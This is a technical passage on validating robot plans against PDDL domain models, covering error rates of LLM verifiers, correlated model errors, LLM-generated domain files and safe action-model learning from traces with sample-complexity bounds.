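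The error rates may also change as planners improve. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), language models judged each other's answers to maths problems and other questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

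False rejections also cluster. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers, describes one that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Zhou and colleagues traced many such rejections to judges that solved the problem incorrectly themselves and then rejected the correct answer. VAL doesn't solve the problem itself, but a long plan with many different actions relies on more entries in the domain model than a short one, so it is more likely to be wrongly rejected because of a tightening flaw.

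### Losing track and being wrong about the world

Some bad plans are easier for a simulation to catch than others. In a bookkeeping error, the planner has the right rules but loses track of the state. For example, the bad Blocksworld explanation from Verma and colleagues had the hand pick up *b* while *a* was still on top of it. In an error of belief, the planner tracks the state correctly but has the wrong rules. Its rules may, for instance, allow a one-armed robot to open a door while holding a plate.

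If the domain model has the right rules, exact simulation catches every bookkeeping error that makes the plan fail, however long the plan is. It catches a false belief only if the domain model contains the correct fact. The error in the four-step cup plan could be of either kind. The planner may have failed to track that the cupboard was shut, or it may have treated the cupboard as an open shelf.

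Better planners make fewer tracking errors, so false assumptions probably cause a larger share of their remaining failures. If the domain model has the same gaps as before, a larger share of bad plans will then pass. This would resemble the drop from 68% to 17% that Zhou and colleagues measured, though with a different cause.

A language model's false beliefs can persist even when the task includes the correct rule. *Code over Words* (2026) uses "semantic inertia" to mean a model's tendency to rely on what it learned in training when the stated rules contradict it. To counter this, the researchers had the model write the current rules as a Python program, which a conventional planner used to search for actions. They also trained the model on pairs of identical scenes with contradictory rules so that its program would follow the stated rules. Asking for an explicit world model may therefore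 not be enough to remove an old belief.

### When one language model writes both the plan and the domain model

The obvious way to automate a check is to ask the language model that wrote the plan for a domain model too. The case against doing so goes as follows:

1. The language model has a false belief about some action, and its plan depends on it.
2. The same belief shapes the domain model it writes.
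3. Nothing corrects the domain model before the check.
4. The validator compares the plan with the domain model and with nothing else.
5. So the validator accepts the plan, and the plan fails in the world.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes the same argument about coding agents. An agent that misreads a specification can write a program and tests that agree with each other but are both wrong. Such a check still catches bookkeeping errors, so it may look effective in a trial where those are common.

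A belief that spoiled a language model's plan may not turn up again in the domain model it writes, because writing down everything that an action requires is a different task from listing the steps of a recipe. A language model that leaves "open the cupboard" out of a plan might well include the open door when asked what "take" needs. Similarly, GPT-5.4 had fewer latent failures in Lu and colleagues' kitchen setting once the prompt asked about food safety. The argument that a belief will recur is much stronger when the language model would state that belief if asked.

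Some evidence suggests that language models are especially poor at detecting their own mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites Tsui's finding that 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four language models repair programs after updates to Python, Node.js and SQLite had changed how they behaved. Each model also wrote test inputs for the repairs. Three open-weight models' own tests let through about 33% of their wrong repairs, while tests by a stronger model, GPT-5.6-luna, let through 5% to 17%. The weaker models had often failed to write any valid test, which explains the gap better than blindness to their own mistakes does. On the 21 tasks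 where every model had valid tests, the models' own tests let through 16% of wrong repairs and tests by other models let through 19%, although the number of wrong repairs was small.

A language model's false beliefs could affect the tests in this experiment in fewer ways than they could affect a domain model. The language models chose only the test inputs, and the correct outputs came from running the old program. A misunderstanding could therefore lead a model to test the wrong thing, but it couldn't change which outputs counted as correct. A language model that writes a domain model's preconditions and effects also sets the standard for correctness. Experiments with code and quiz questions can't establish how often it would repeat the plan's mistake when writing them.

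One reply to the argument is to take the domain model from a separate source, such as a manual, a set of traces or a simulator. A log of the robot failing to get a cup out of a closed cupboard contradicts the false belief that it can, whatever the language model outputs. Chen and colleagues used the old program as their separate source, and their basic check blocked only about 1% of correct repairs, far fewer than the self-written suites in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. The separate source probably helped, but the tasks were too different to credit it with the whole gap.

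Separate sources have gaps, though, and language models fill them in. *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models Through Environment-Grounded Interaction* (2025) describes a robot system in which a language model writes the domain model from its own knowledge. A simulator then tests the plan by comparing expected effects with observed ones. But the system could not recognise in the simulator the facts that the language model had invented, so it assumed their definitions were correct.

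Another reply is to have a different language model write or review the domain model. This helps less when the two models make the same mistakes, and different models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

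Models can share more errors than random picking would produce simply because some wrong answers are common across all models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this with 38 models and ten benchmarks. They also measured how similar the models' writing was by how well their texts compressed together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. A very different reviewer would therefore still have about half the excess overlap of a similar one.

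Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found the same pattern in complete programs. They collected 48 programs from several coding agents, all written to one specification for a missile-defence system, and ran them on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many programs, across different agents and programming languages, drew the circle through three points where the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. Although the failures were far from independent, a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

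A reviewing model also has to be good at finding errors. In *Text2World* (2025), a language model judged whether generated PDDL domains contained semantic errors and was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Current models would probably do better. *Who Verifies the Builder?* adds that the reviewing agent shouldn't see the first agent's code, tests or reasoning, because it might pick up the same misreading from them.

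The remaining reply is human review. People know that cupboards have doors, and someone standing in the kitchen can check the facts even when language models share a false belief. But reviewers can easily overlook an entry that is missing from a long file, and humans also share mistakes. Ron and colleagues modelled their experiment on one from 1986, in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to do the same task without communicating, and their failures overlapped far more than expected by chance. Reviewers may find plans easier to judge than rules. Someone who can't read PDDL can still tell that a plan to take a cup from a closed cupboard won't work, and if the world model accepts that plan, it has a loosening flaw.

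### Scoring a plan across several candidate models

When the modeller knows which entries in a domain model are doubtful, the check can return a score instead of a yes or no. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets the modeller mark a precondition or effect as merely possible and give it a probability. Each doubtful entry is either real or not, so *K* of them produce 2^K candidate models. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the candidates in which it reaches the goal.

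Suppose the modeller thinks there is a 90% chance that "take" needs an open cupboard and a 20% chance that "open" needs a key, which the robot doesn't have. If the two doubts are independent, there are four candidate world models.

| "take" needs an open cupboard | "open" needs a key | Probability | Plan without "open" | Plan with "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.72 | fails | works |
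| yes | yes | 0.18 | fails | fails |
| no | no | 0.08 | works | works |
| no | yes | 0.02 | works | fails |

Each plan works in two of the four candidates, but the plan without "open" has a robustness of 0.10 and the plan with it has 0.80, because the candidates have different weights. A robustness of 0.80 doesn't mean that each attempt has an 80% chance of success, because if the cupboard needs a key, the plan will fail every time.

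The robustness score depends on whether the plan continues after an action fails. VAL stops at the failure, but Nguyen and colleagues let the plan continue from the unchanged state, so that a later action can serve as a backup. In their example, a two-step plan with three doubtful entries works in six of eight candidate models, for a robustness of 0.75. If the modeller is 90% sure that the first action requires a condition that doesn't hold, the score falls to 0.55. Under VAL's stricter convention, the plan works in only four candidates, and the two scores become 0.50 and 0.10.

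Twenty doubtful entries produce more than a million candidates. If all preconditions and goals are positive and we use VAL's convention, the earlier proof lets us check just two of them first. The strictest candidate includes every doubtful precondition and delete effect but no doubtful add effect, and the loosest does the opposite. If a plan works under the strictest candidate, it works under all of them, and its robustness is 1. If it fails under the loosest, it fails under all of them, and its robustness is 0. Two runs of VAL per plan are therefore enough to find which plans depend on the doubtful entries, and only those need a score.

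Nguyen and colleagues take the probabilities from the modeller and use one half where the modeller has no opinion. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) generates a weighted set of candidates and looks for the plan most likely to succeed across them, lowering the required score until it finds one. A language model could supply the weights. In *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) point out that many different edits to a domain can make the same plan valid, and that search alone gives no basis for choosing among them. They had a language model pick the more plausible edits, with promising results, but picking a plausible edit is easier than giving it an accurate probability.

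Robustness also assumes that the true model is among the candidates. If one language model writes ten domain models and all of them let the robot reach through a closed door, a plan that omits the "open" action works in all ten. Han's mathematics implies a limit on how much adding candidates can help. Suppose 60% of plans are good, a tenth of the bad ones depend on an error that every candidate shares, and the check never rejects a good plan. For every 60 good plans, 4 bad ones will then pass no matter how many candidates must accept a plan, so at most about 94% of accepted plans can be good. Raising that limit requires at least one candidate from a source that doesn't make the shared error.

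## Domain models written by a language model from text

The number of errors that a set of candidate models shares depends on where the models come from. The most direct source is a language model that reads an English description of each action and writes its preconditions and effects in PDDL. Guan and colleagues built the first complete system of this kind in 2023. GPT-4 wrote the domain models, experts corrected them, and VAL checked plans against the corrected models. Later methods keep much of this procedure but try to do without the experts.

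### From a description to a domain file

Guan and colleagues asked GPT-4 for one action at a time. Each prompt had five parts:

- instructions for the task
- two finished actions from Blocksworld, to show the format
- a description of the domain and the robot, including the limits of its single gripper
- a short description of the action
- a list of the predicates available so far

A predicate is the template for a fact, such as "*x* is open". The list of predicates starts empty, so GPT-4 has to invent every predicate and define it in English. Each new predicate joins the list, and later actions can reuse it. Without the list, the action "open" might make a cupboard `opened` while the action "take" requires it to be `is-open`. A validator would treat these as two unrelated facts, so opening the cupboard would never allow the robot to take the cup.

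Because the list grows as GPT-4 writes each action, the earliest actions get the least help from it. If GPT-4 writes "pick up" before "open", the list contains nothing yet about furniture being shut. Guan and colleagues therefore ran the whole process twice, the second time with the full list in every prompt. They chose not to ask for all the actions at once, partly because the prompt might have been too long for the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in.

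The prompt gave GPT-4 some of the conditions. The description of "pick up" included a note that the furniture should be open if it can be opened. This is the condition that the four-step cup plan violates, and GPT-4 only had to translate it. In a separate test on the household domain, the descriptions were minimal and GPT-4 had to propose the conditions itself. It made about 45 errors, but the standard was looser, since the model only had to connect the actions sensibly.

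### GPT-4's 59 errors

Graduate students who knew PDDL read the three domain models from the main test and marked everything that needed correcting.

| Domain | Actions | Parameters, preconditions and effects | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 |
| Tyreworld (changing a wheel) | 13 | 108 | 4 |

Of the 59 errors counted for GPT-4, only three were syntax errors, and the other 56 were wrong or missing statements about the world. The count excludes the simplest syntax errors, such as giving a new predicate the name of an old one, which a script had already caught and sent back to GPT-4. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo made at least 350 errors, too many for the students to count exactly.

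The household model had about one error for every five entries, while the Logistics and Tyreworld models had one for every 27. Logistics and Tyreworld come from planning competitions, so the finished files may well have been in GPT-4's training data. The household domain was made for the study, so its error rate is a better guide to how accurately GPT-4 would have described a real kitchen.

For the action "pick up", the prompt said that the object shouldn't be on top of other objects, and GPT-4 made this a precondition. It left out the condition that nothing should be on top of the object, although a suitable predicate was available from the action "stack". The domain model therefore lets the robot pull the bottom book out of a pile, and VAL would accept a plan that does so.

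A user doesn't need to read PDDL to correct such errors. GPT-4 translates each action into English, the user points out mistakes in English, and GPT-4 revises the action in the same conversation. For example, its first version of "inflate wheel" didn't require a pump. When an expert pointed this out, GPT-4 added a pump as a parameter but gave it the type "pump", which didn't exist in the domain. An automatic message reported the unknown type, and GPT-4 changed it to "small object".

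GPT-4 fixed all 56 factual errors after 59 messages of this kind. Two of the three extra messages were needed because GPT-4 had introduced a new error while fixing an old one. The procedure works well if somebody notices the errors, but Guan and colleagues warn that a person might certify a wrong model as correct.

### What the plan-checking experiment can show

Guan and colleagues then compared three ways of planning on 27 household tasks and 21 logistics tasks.

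| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with feedback from VAL | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward, searching the same domain model | 95% | 100% |

In the middle row, GPT-4 wrote a complete plan and VAL checked it. If it found a fault, another call to GPT-4 translated VAL's error message into English, and the planner tried again, up to eight times.

One household plan had the robot fetch a spoon from a lunch box in the fridge. VAL stopped the plan at step 10 of 20, when the robot had opened the fridge and reached for the spoon, because the lunch box was shut and the fridge had no flat surface to work on. A person would open the box where it is, but this robot has to carry it to a countertop first. That condition came from the prompt, and GPT-4 probably would not have guessed it.

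By this time the experts had corrected the domain models. Guan and colleagues write that they solved the tasks with the corrected versions, and their prompts support this. The description of "pick up" that the planner received requires that nothing be on top of the object, the condition the experts had marked as missing.

The rise from 15% to 48% was therefore achieved with a domain model that people had checked entry by entry. The experiment doesn't show how well VAL would have judged plans with the 59 errors still in place, and some of those errors were serious. GPT-4's first version of "put an object into a bowl" required the robot to be holding the object and the object to be lying on the countertop. Picking something up makes the second condition false, so VAL would have rejected any plan to pick up an apple and put it in a bowl. GPT-4 could have revised such a plan eight times without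 VAL accepting it.

Plans also seem to have been judged against the corrected model, so the table wouldn't show an error that the experts overlooked. Fast Downward's few failures came from GPT-4's translation of the user's request into a formal goal. Fast Downward's plans weren't always what a person would want, though. They sometimes left a knife on the toaster, which no rule in the model forbids.

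The gap between 48% and 95% comes from GPT-4's planning, since both methods used the same domain model. When a plan was rejected, GPT-4 often proposed the same one again. The best current models plan far better than GPT-4 did in May 2023, so the gap would probably be much smaller today.

### Looking for contradictions inside the draft

Guan and colleagues needed people who could spot 56 false statements. A program can reduce this work by checking the draft for internal contradictions. In *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the domain and the problem together in JSON, a common data format with far more examples in its training data than PDDL. A program then converted the result to PDDL.

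Before the conversion, another program runs about 15 kinds of checks for errors such as a parameter of the wrong type, an action that mentions an object missing from its own parameter list, or a goal fact that no action can bring about. Each error message comes with a suggested repair, and GPT-4 rewrites the draft until no errors are left or 15 rounds have passed.

Smirnov and colleagues ran this method five times on each of five domains. The first drafts had 11 errors on average for Gripper, a simple domain about carrying balls between rooms, and 119 for Tyreworld. Almost two thirds of the errors were wrong types and undeclared parameters. All but one of the 25 runs ended without errors, but a consistent draft could still be useless. In four of the five Tyreworld runs, the planner found that the goal was unreachable.

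These checks mostly compare the draft with itself, so they can't catch a missing fact about the world, such as that a cupboard has a door. A later step can hint at such gaps. If the planner finds a plan, the program lists the actions that the plan never uses. For example, if "take" lacks the condition that the cupboard be open, the planner finds the four-step plan for the cup and "open" appears on the list, which might lead someone to ask what that action is for.

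In the pizza and logistics domains, plans used only about half of the actions. Smirnov and colleagues attribute unused actions to missing dependencies of this sort, but an action can also go unused when nothing is wrong with the domain. For example, a parcel that stays within one city doesn't need an aeroplane. Smirnov and colleagues didn't feed the list of unused actions back to GPT-4 automatically, and they still expect a person to correct errors of meaning in the final draft. They estimate that this takes a few minutes, compared with hours for writing a domain from scratch.

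### Searching over feedback messages

An automatic check can go further if it has some information about the true domain. Oswald, Oblinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, use two kinds:

- **Plans that are known to work.** VAL runs each of them in the draft and reports any unmet precondition or goal. A rejected plan means that the draft is too strict somewhere.
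- **Landmarks.** A landmark is a set of actions of which every working plan contains at least one. "Open the cupboard" is a landmark of the cup problem. If a planner finds plans in the draft that never open the cupboard, the language model gets a message that this action has to occur. Such a draft is too permissive.

A draft may produce several messages, and the order in which the language model receives them can affect the result. Most methods revise a single draft. Tantakoun and colleagues criticise this in their survey of about 80 works because one draft may miss necessary constraints. Oswald and colleagues instead keep a tree of drafts, with the first draft as the root and a different revision for each message. The program continues from the most promising draft, judged by its depth in the tree and by how many of the known plans still fail in it.

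They tested this on eight domains, with 20 runs for each domain and method. The score is the average of two percentages: how many of the true domain's plans work in the draft, and how many of the draft's plans work in the true domain. A draft that lets everything through can therefore still score about 50%. With GPT-5-mini, the average scores were as follows:

| Feedback | One message chosen at random | Search over messages |
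|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 71% | 72% |
| Known plans | 64% | 68% |
| Both | 67% | 71% |

Without feedback, the score was 54%. Feedback helped, but perfect scores remained rare, rising from 17 of 160 runs to at most 35. The search made little difference, and in a hiking domain it even lowered the score from 90% to 67% when the feedback came from known plans.

This may be partly because of how the search scores its drafts. The search stops as soon as all the known plans pass, and a draft that is too permissive passes them all. Even a draft with no preconditions would pass them, as long as its effects let the plans reach their goals.

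Landmark feedback worked about as well as known plans, or better, and it requires less of the user. Someone who has never seen PDDL can say that you always have to open the cupboard. In the experiment, though, a program computed the landmarks from the true domain, which a user who needs to generate a domain wouldn't have. A person would probably supply fewer landmarks and get some wrong.

### Editing the model like a program

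In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), a language model works on the domain file the way a coding agent works on source code. It can create, read and edit the PDDL files, and it chooses which checks to run and when. VAL's parser blocks any edit that would break the syntax. Fast Downward searches for a plan and, if there is none, reports which actions and goal facts are unreachable.

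Another tool, PlanAgent, passes the plan and the English description to a second language-model call. This call doesn't include the PDDL, so the model has to check whether the steps make sense in the situation described. The agent stops when it marks the files as finished or after 50 steps.

The test had 106 problems from four domains. The agent received a description of the situation and the names of the actions, but no predicates, preconditions or effects. A separate simulator ran the final plans. All methods used the same language model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, and ran once on each problem.

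| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 95 (89.6%) |
| Direct planning with chain of thought, no PDDL | 79 (74.5%) |
| NL2Plan, a fixed sequence of PDDL steps | 48 (45.3%) |
| VML_PDDL, which selects among several drafts and refines them | 37 (34.9%) |

The two older PDDL methods did worse than the language model planning on its own, so a poor formal model can be worse than none. Much of their trouble was with syntax. A version of PDDLCoder that used the same tools in a fixed order solved only 60 problems, which suggests that letting the agent choose its next step helped.

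Of PDDLCoder's 11 failures, two ended without a plan and nine with a plan that didn't work. Fast Downward found those nine plans by searching the generated domain, so they were valid in it but failed because the domain didn't match the world. A language model had to rename the actions for the simulator and made mistakes in about 2% of cases, so one or two of the nine may have failed for that reason instead.

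Without PlanAgent, the number of solved problems fell to 73 and the number of plans that didn't work rose from 9 to 28. Most of the difference came from Ring and Peg, a new domain in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs. The generated models often let the arm take a ring from underneath another one. GPT-4 made the same mistake with the pile of books, and PlanAgent could point it out because it is easier to see in a plan than in a list of preconditions. On Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, the agent did slightly better without PlanAgent, solving 17 of 20 problems instead of 15.

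The plan reviewer is also a language model, and its quality varies a good deal. With Gemma 4 31B in place of DeepSeek, PDDLCoder solved 65 problems and returned 31 plans that didn't work. Laule and colleagues attribute these failures to missed faults in the plans. With Llama 4 Scout, PDDLCoder solved no problems, mostly because the model couldn't produce valid syntax.

### Domains that no model has seen

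Hanoi has been in textbooks for decades, and Elevator and Satellite are also established planning domains, so a language model may be recalling them instead of working them out from the description. Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues (2026), in *ALPSBench*, note that chatbots now often reproduce whole textbook domains without being asked. They wrote 24 new domains by hand, including one about firefighters who clear debris to reach trapped civilians, and had nine language models generate the actions. The models included GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but none of the strongest models of 2026.

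This task was easier than GPT-4's in 2023 because the prompts gave an English definition of every predicate. Syntax was hardly a problem any more. With up to three rounds of correction, GPT-5-mini wrote files that parsed for all 24 domains, and most of the language models produced domains in which a planner could find plans.

Few of those domains agreed with the reference model. For the 16 easy and medium domains, a planner generated up to 100 plans for each of two problems in both the generated and reference versions, and VAL checked whether each version's plans worked in the other. *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) introduced this test. The best result was five matching domains out of 16, or four when the models wrote the actions one by one and could revise earlier ones.

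A domain fails the test if the two versions disagree on even one plan. A failed domain may still give the right verdict on most plans, so five out of 16 is the share of domains with no detectable flaw, not the share of correct verdicts.

The eight hard domains use more advanced features of PDDL, such as actions whose effects depend on the circumstances. For these, the researchers compared only one plan from each version, on four problems per domain. Even so, the best model, gpt-oss-120b, produced mutually valid plans for 34% of the problems.

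The language models were better at effects than at preconditions. With the most detailed descriptions, GPT-5-mini scored 96 out of 100 for effects and 81 for preconditions, where both missing and superfluous entries lowered the score. Those descriptions mention every precondition that the action makes false. For "take", they would mention that the cup is in the cupboard and the hand is empty, but not that the door is open, because it is still open afterwards. Conditions that an action needs but doesn't change are easy to forget when describing the action, and the language model has to supply them from general knowledge.

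A language model can fill in much of an action's definition from general knowledge. When the prompt contained only an action's name and parameters, the results were about as good as with a one-line summary. A name like "light-fire" suggests most of what the action needs. This works as long as the action does what its name suggests, which is less certain for an unusual robot or an unfamiliar machine.

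### Finding the fault in an action

Tantakoun, Garey and their co-authors also tested whether language models could find errors in a domain file, which could let them take over the work of the graduate students. They took actions from the eight medium domains, altered some by adding, removing or reversing an entry, and asked the nine models whether each action was faulty and, if so, what was wrong with it.

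On the yes-or-no questions, the models missed 50 of 432 faults (12%) and reported a fault in 189 of 648 cases where there was none (29%). As with rejected plans, how much a report can be trusted depends on how common real faults are. In the test, 40% of the actions were faulty, and two thirds of the reported faults were real. If only 10% of the actions were faulty, about a quarter of the reported faults would be real, and an agent that acted on every report would damage many correct actions.

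Missing entries were the hardest to find. When the models had to name the faulty entry, they were right 55% of the time if it was superfluous and 45% if it was missing. A superfluous entry appears in the file, but a model has to work out a missing one from knowledge of the domain.

On 40 open questions that gave no hint about the type of error, the average model fully diagnosed 58% of the cases, and the best model, o4-mini, fully diagnosed 75%. These figures are much better than the near-chance result in *Text2World*, though the tasks differ. An expert would still have to check the file afterwards, because the models miss some errors and report others that don't exist.

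### Flaws that recur

The same kinds of flaws recur across studies. Most of the examples below come from the uncorrected models that Guan and colleagues published.

| Flaw | Example | The check becomes |
|---|---|---|
| No condition on neighbouring objects | the robot can take the bottom book from a pile | too permissive |
| No condition on the tool or appliance | the robot can wipe a table with any clean, washable object it is holding | too permissive |
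| Missing delete effect | after moving, the robot is still at its old place as well (GPT-3.5-Turbo) | too permissive |
| Condition that should apply only to some objects | a rubbish bin has to be open even if it has no lid | too strict |
| Conditions that can't both hold | to take a nut off a wheel hub, the robot must already be holding it | too strict |
| Missing add effect | after stacking one book on another, the model has no record of which book is underneath | too strict |
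| Condition on the wrong object | the food to be sliced has to lie on the countertop instead of the cutting board | both |

The last row has two consequences because a wrong condition is both an extra condition and a missing one. VAL would reject a plan that puts a potato on the board before slicing it, and accept one that slices it on the bare countertop next to the board. Swapped parameters have the same two effects. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) reports that language models often swapped the two blocks in the preconditions of "stack", so that the wrong block had to be in the robot's hand.

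GPT-4's first version of the action "heat food with a microwave" had two flaws. It didn't require the appliance to be a microwave, so any closed cupboard would have worked. It also required the food to be both in a bowl and directly in the appliance, which was impossible because putting food in a bowl removes it from the surface it was on. No plan could include the action, so nobody would have seen the first flaw in a plan. If an expert had fixed only the second flaw, the model would have allowed the robot to heat food in a cupboard.

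PDDLCoder and similar systems revise a domain model until a planner can find a plan with it. Errors that make the model too strict often leave the planner without a plan, so they prompt further revision. A missing precondition makes a plan easier to find, so revision can end without correcting it. Models revised this way probably err towards accepting invalid plans.

Permissive flaws also dominate without such a loop. In ALPSBench, the only automatic feedback was on syntax. On the hard domains, the most common disagreement was still that the reference model's plan worked in the generated domain, while the generated domain's plan failed in the reference model. Tantakoun and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing preconditions. Someone who checks a robot's plans against such a domain is therefore more likely to accept a bad plan than to reject a good one.

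## Domain models learned from traces

An algorithm can also learn a domain model from a log of what a robot has done. Models written from text tend to be too permissive. A model learned from a log may reject some good plans, but it accepts no bad ones as long as the log is complete and correct. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, developed this method for settings where a failed action is unacceptable, such as a team of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a human body and can't stop to replan. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, extended it to actions with parameters, such as "take *i* from *c*", so that taking a cup also counts as evidence about taking a plate.

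### Starting from every possible precondition

The algorithm uses traces of successful actions, divided into triples ⟨s, a, s′⟩ of the state before, the action and the state after. Such traces leave a lot open. A domain model whose actions have the right effects but no preconditions fits all of them, and it would accept the four-step cup plan. Many learning algorithms stop once they have found some model that fits. SAM learning (short for "safe action model"), the algorithm of Juba and colleagues, returns the most cautious one:

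1. It lists every fact about an action's own parameters, makes each fact and its negation a precondition, and gives the action no effects.
2. For each time the action succeeded, it strikes out the preconditions that were false just before.
3. It adds as an effect whatever was false before the action and true afterwards. Negations count too, so a fact that disappears becomes a delete effect.

At first, every action is impossible because its preconditions contradict each other. For example, taking a cup requires the cupboard to be both open and closed. An action's first success removes one condition from each contradictory pair.

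Suppose the log contains two short traces. In trace A, the robot starts at the table with an empty hand, goes to the closed cupboard, opens it and takes the cup. In trace B, it stands at the table with a cup in its hand and puts the cup down. SAM learning gets all the effects right from these four steps, and it learns the following preconditions:

| Action | Learned preconditions | Not required in reality |
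|---|---|---|
| go from *x* to *y* | robot at *x*, robot not at *y*, hand empty | robot not at *y*, hand empty |
| open *c* | robot at *c*, *c* closed, hand empty | *c* closed |
| take *i* from *c* | robot at *c*, *c* open, *i* in *c*, hand empty, not holding *i* | not holding *i* |
| put *i* on *s* | robot at *s*, holding *i*, hand not empty, *i* not on *s* | hand not empty, *i* not on *s* |

Most of the extra conditions are harmless. For example, requiring that the robot not hold the cup changes nothing when its hand must already be empty. But "go" now requires an empty hand, because the log contains only one trip, which the robot made with an empty hand. The correct five-step plan therefore fails the check at its fourth step, when the robot carries the cup to the table.

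A third trace, C, fixes this by showing the robot carrying a plate from the sink to the table. The algorithm then no longer requires an empty hand for "go", regardless of the places or the object carried. The five-step plan now passes, but the four-step plan still fails. No correct trace can change that, because the robot never succeeds in taking anything out of a closed cupboard.

Other good plans may stay rejected for a long time. A language model that can't tell whether the cupboard is open might include "open" to be safe, which does no harm under the real rules. The learned model rejects the plan if the cupboard is already open, and a sensible robot may never produce the trace that would correct this. The learned model also never allows an action that doesn't occur in the log, such as "close".

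### Why an accepted plan works

Suppose the learned model allows an action *a* in a state *s*.

- All the real preconditions of *a* hold in *s*. They were true before every success, so the algorithm never struck them out, and the learned preconditions include them all.
- Every learned effect is real, because the fact changed when the robot did *a*, and only actions change facts.
- A real effect that the model lacks makes no difference in *s*. The algorithm misses an effect only if it was already true before every success. But then it is still among the learned preconditions, so it is already true in *s*.

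The next state is therefore the same in the model and in the world. Both start from the same initial state, so their states match after every step, and a plan that reaches the goal in the model also reaches it in the world.

The third point matters because a missing delete effect would normally make a model too permissive. Suppose that opening the cupboard switches on a light inside, but the light was already on every time. The learned model then lists the light being on as a precondition of "open" instead of an effect. The model doesn't allow the action when the light is off, and when the light is on, the missing effect makes no difference because the light is already on.

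The proof requires a log that records every relevant fact correctly. If the log doesn't record whether cupboards are open, no action can have an open cupboard as a precondition, and the four-step plan passes.

A single misreading can remove a correct precondition from the learned model. If a camera records an open cupboard as closed during one successful "take", the algorithm drops the requirement that the cupboard be open, and no later trace restores it.

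Actions must also be deterministic. If a robot drops one cup in fifty, its log may show "take" working every time, and the action will then always succeed in the learned model. Preconditions and effects must be plain lists of facts, with no conditional effects, and no action may use the same object in two roles. Juba and colleagues remove the last restriction with a longer version of the algorithm. They consider full observation reasonable in video games and in warehouses with reliable sensors. A family kitchen has many more facts that nobody records. The initial state and the goal must still be supplied separately, and safe learning does not protect against errors in them.

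### How many traces are enough

The learned model is safe with any number of traces. With none at all it allows nothing, which is perfectly safe and useless. Juba and colleagues prove that it becomes useful after *m* traces, where

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2 · ln 3 · S + ln(1/δ))

- ε is the share of new solvable problems that the learned model may fail to solve.
- δ is the probability of drawing such unrepresentative traces that the model misses this target.
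- S is the number of possible facts about each action's own parameters, added up over all actions. Formally, it is the sum, over every action A and kind of fact F, of the product over all object types t of arity(A, t)^arity(F, t). Here arity(A, t) is the number of parameters of type t that A has, and likewise for F.

In the cup domain, "go" has three such facts (robot at *x*, robot at *y*, hand empty), "open" has three, "take" has five and "put" has four, so S is 15. With ε and δ both at 5%, the bound is 720 traces. Lowering δ to 1% raises the bound only to 752, but lowering ε to 1% instead raises it to 3,596.

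In the proof, a model is inadequate if it would block more than a share ε of new traces. The chance that a particular inadequate model allows all *m* independent traces is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). Each of the S facts can appear as true, appear as false or be absent, both in the preconditions and in the effects, so there are 3^(2S) possible models, or about 206 trillion for the cup domain. The chance that at least one inadequate model allows all *m* traces is therefore at most 3^(2S) · e^(−εm), and requiring this to be no more than δ gives the bound.

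The number of objects doesn't appear in the formula, which is the main advance over the first version. Stern and Juba treated taking the cup from the left cupboard and taking it from the right one as unrelated actions. Their bound is

m ≥ (2 · ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

where |A| is the number of such grounded actions, |X| the number of variables that describe a state, and *d* the largest number of values a variable can have. A kitchen with five cupboards, five surfaces and 20 items has 295 grounded actions and 27 variables with up to 11 values. At 5% for both ε and δ, the older bound is about 1.15 million traces, compared with 720 for the newer one.

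In practice, far fewer traces can be enough. Juba and colleagues tested SAM learning on 12 competition domains. It recovered the real model from a single trace in 11 of them and from two traces in the other, a domain about parking cars. However, they stopped each run when the learned model matched the real one, and a user without the real model wouldn't know when that had happened.

The bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a planner using the learned model can solve all but a fraction ε of new solvable problems. It holds only for problems from the same source as the traces, so a bound based on traces of making breakfast does not apply to laundry problems.

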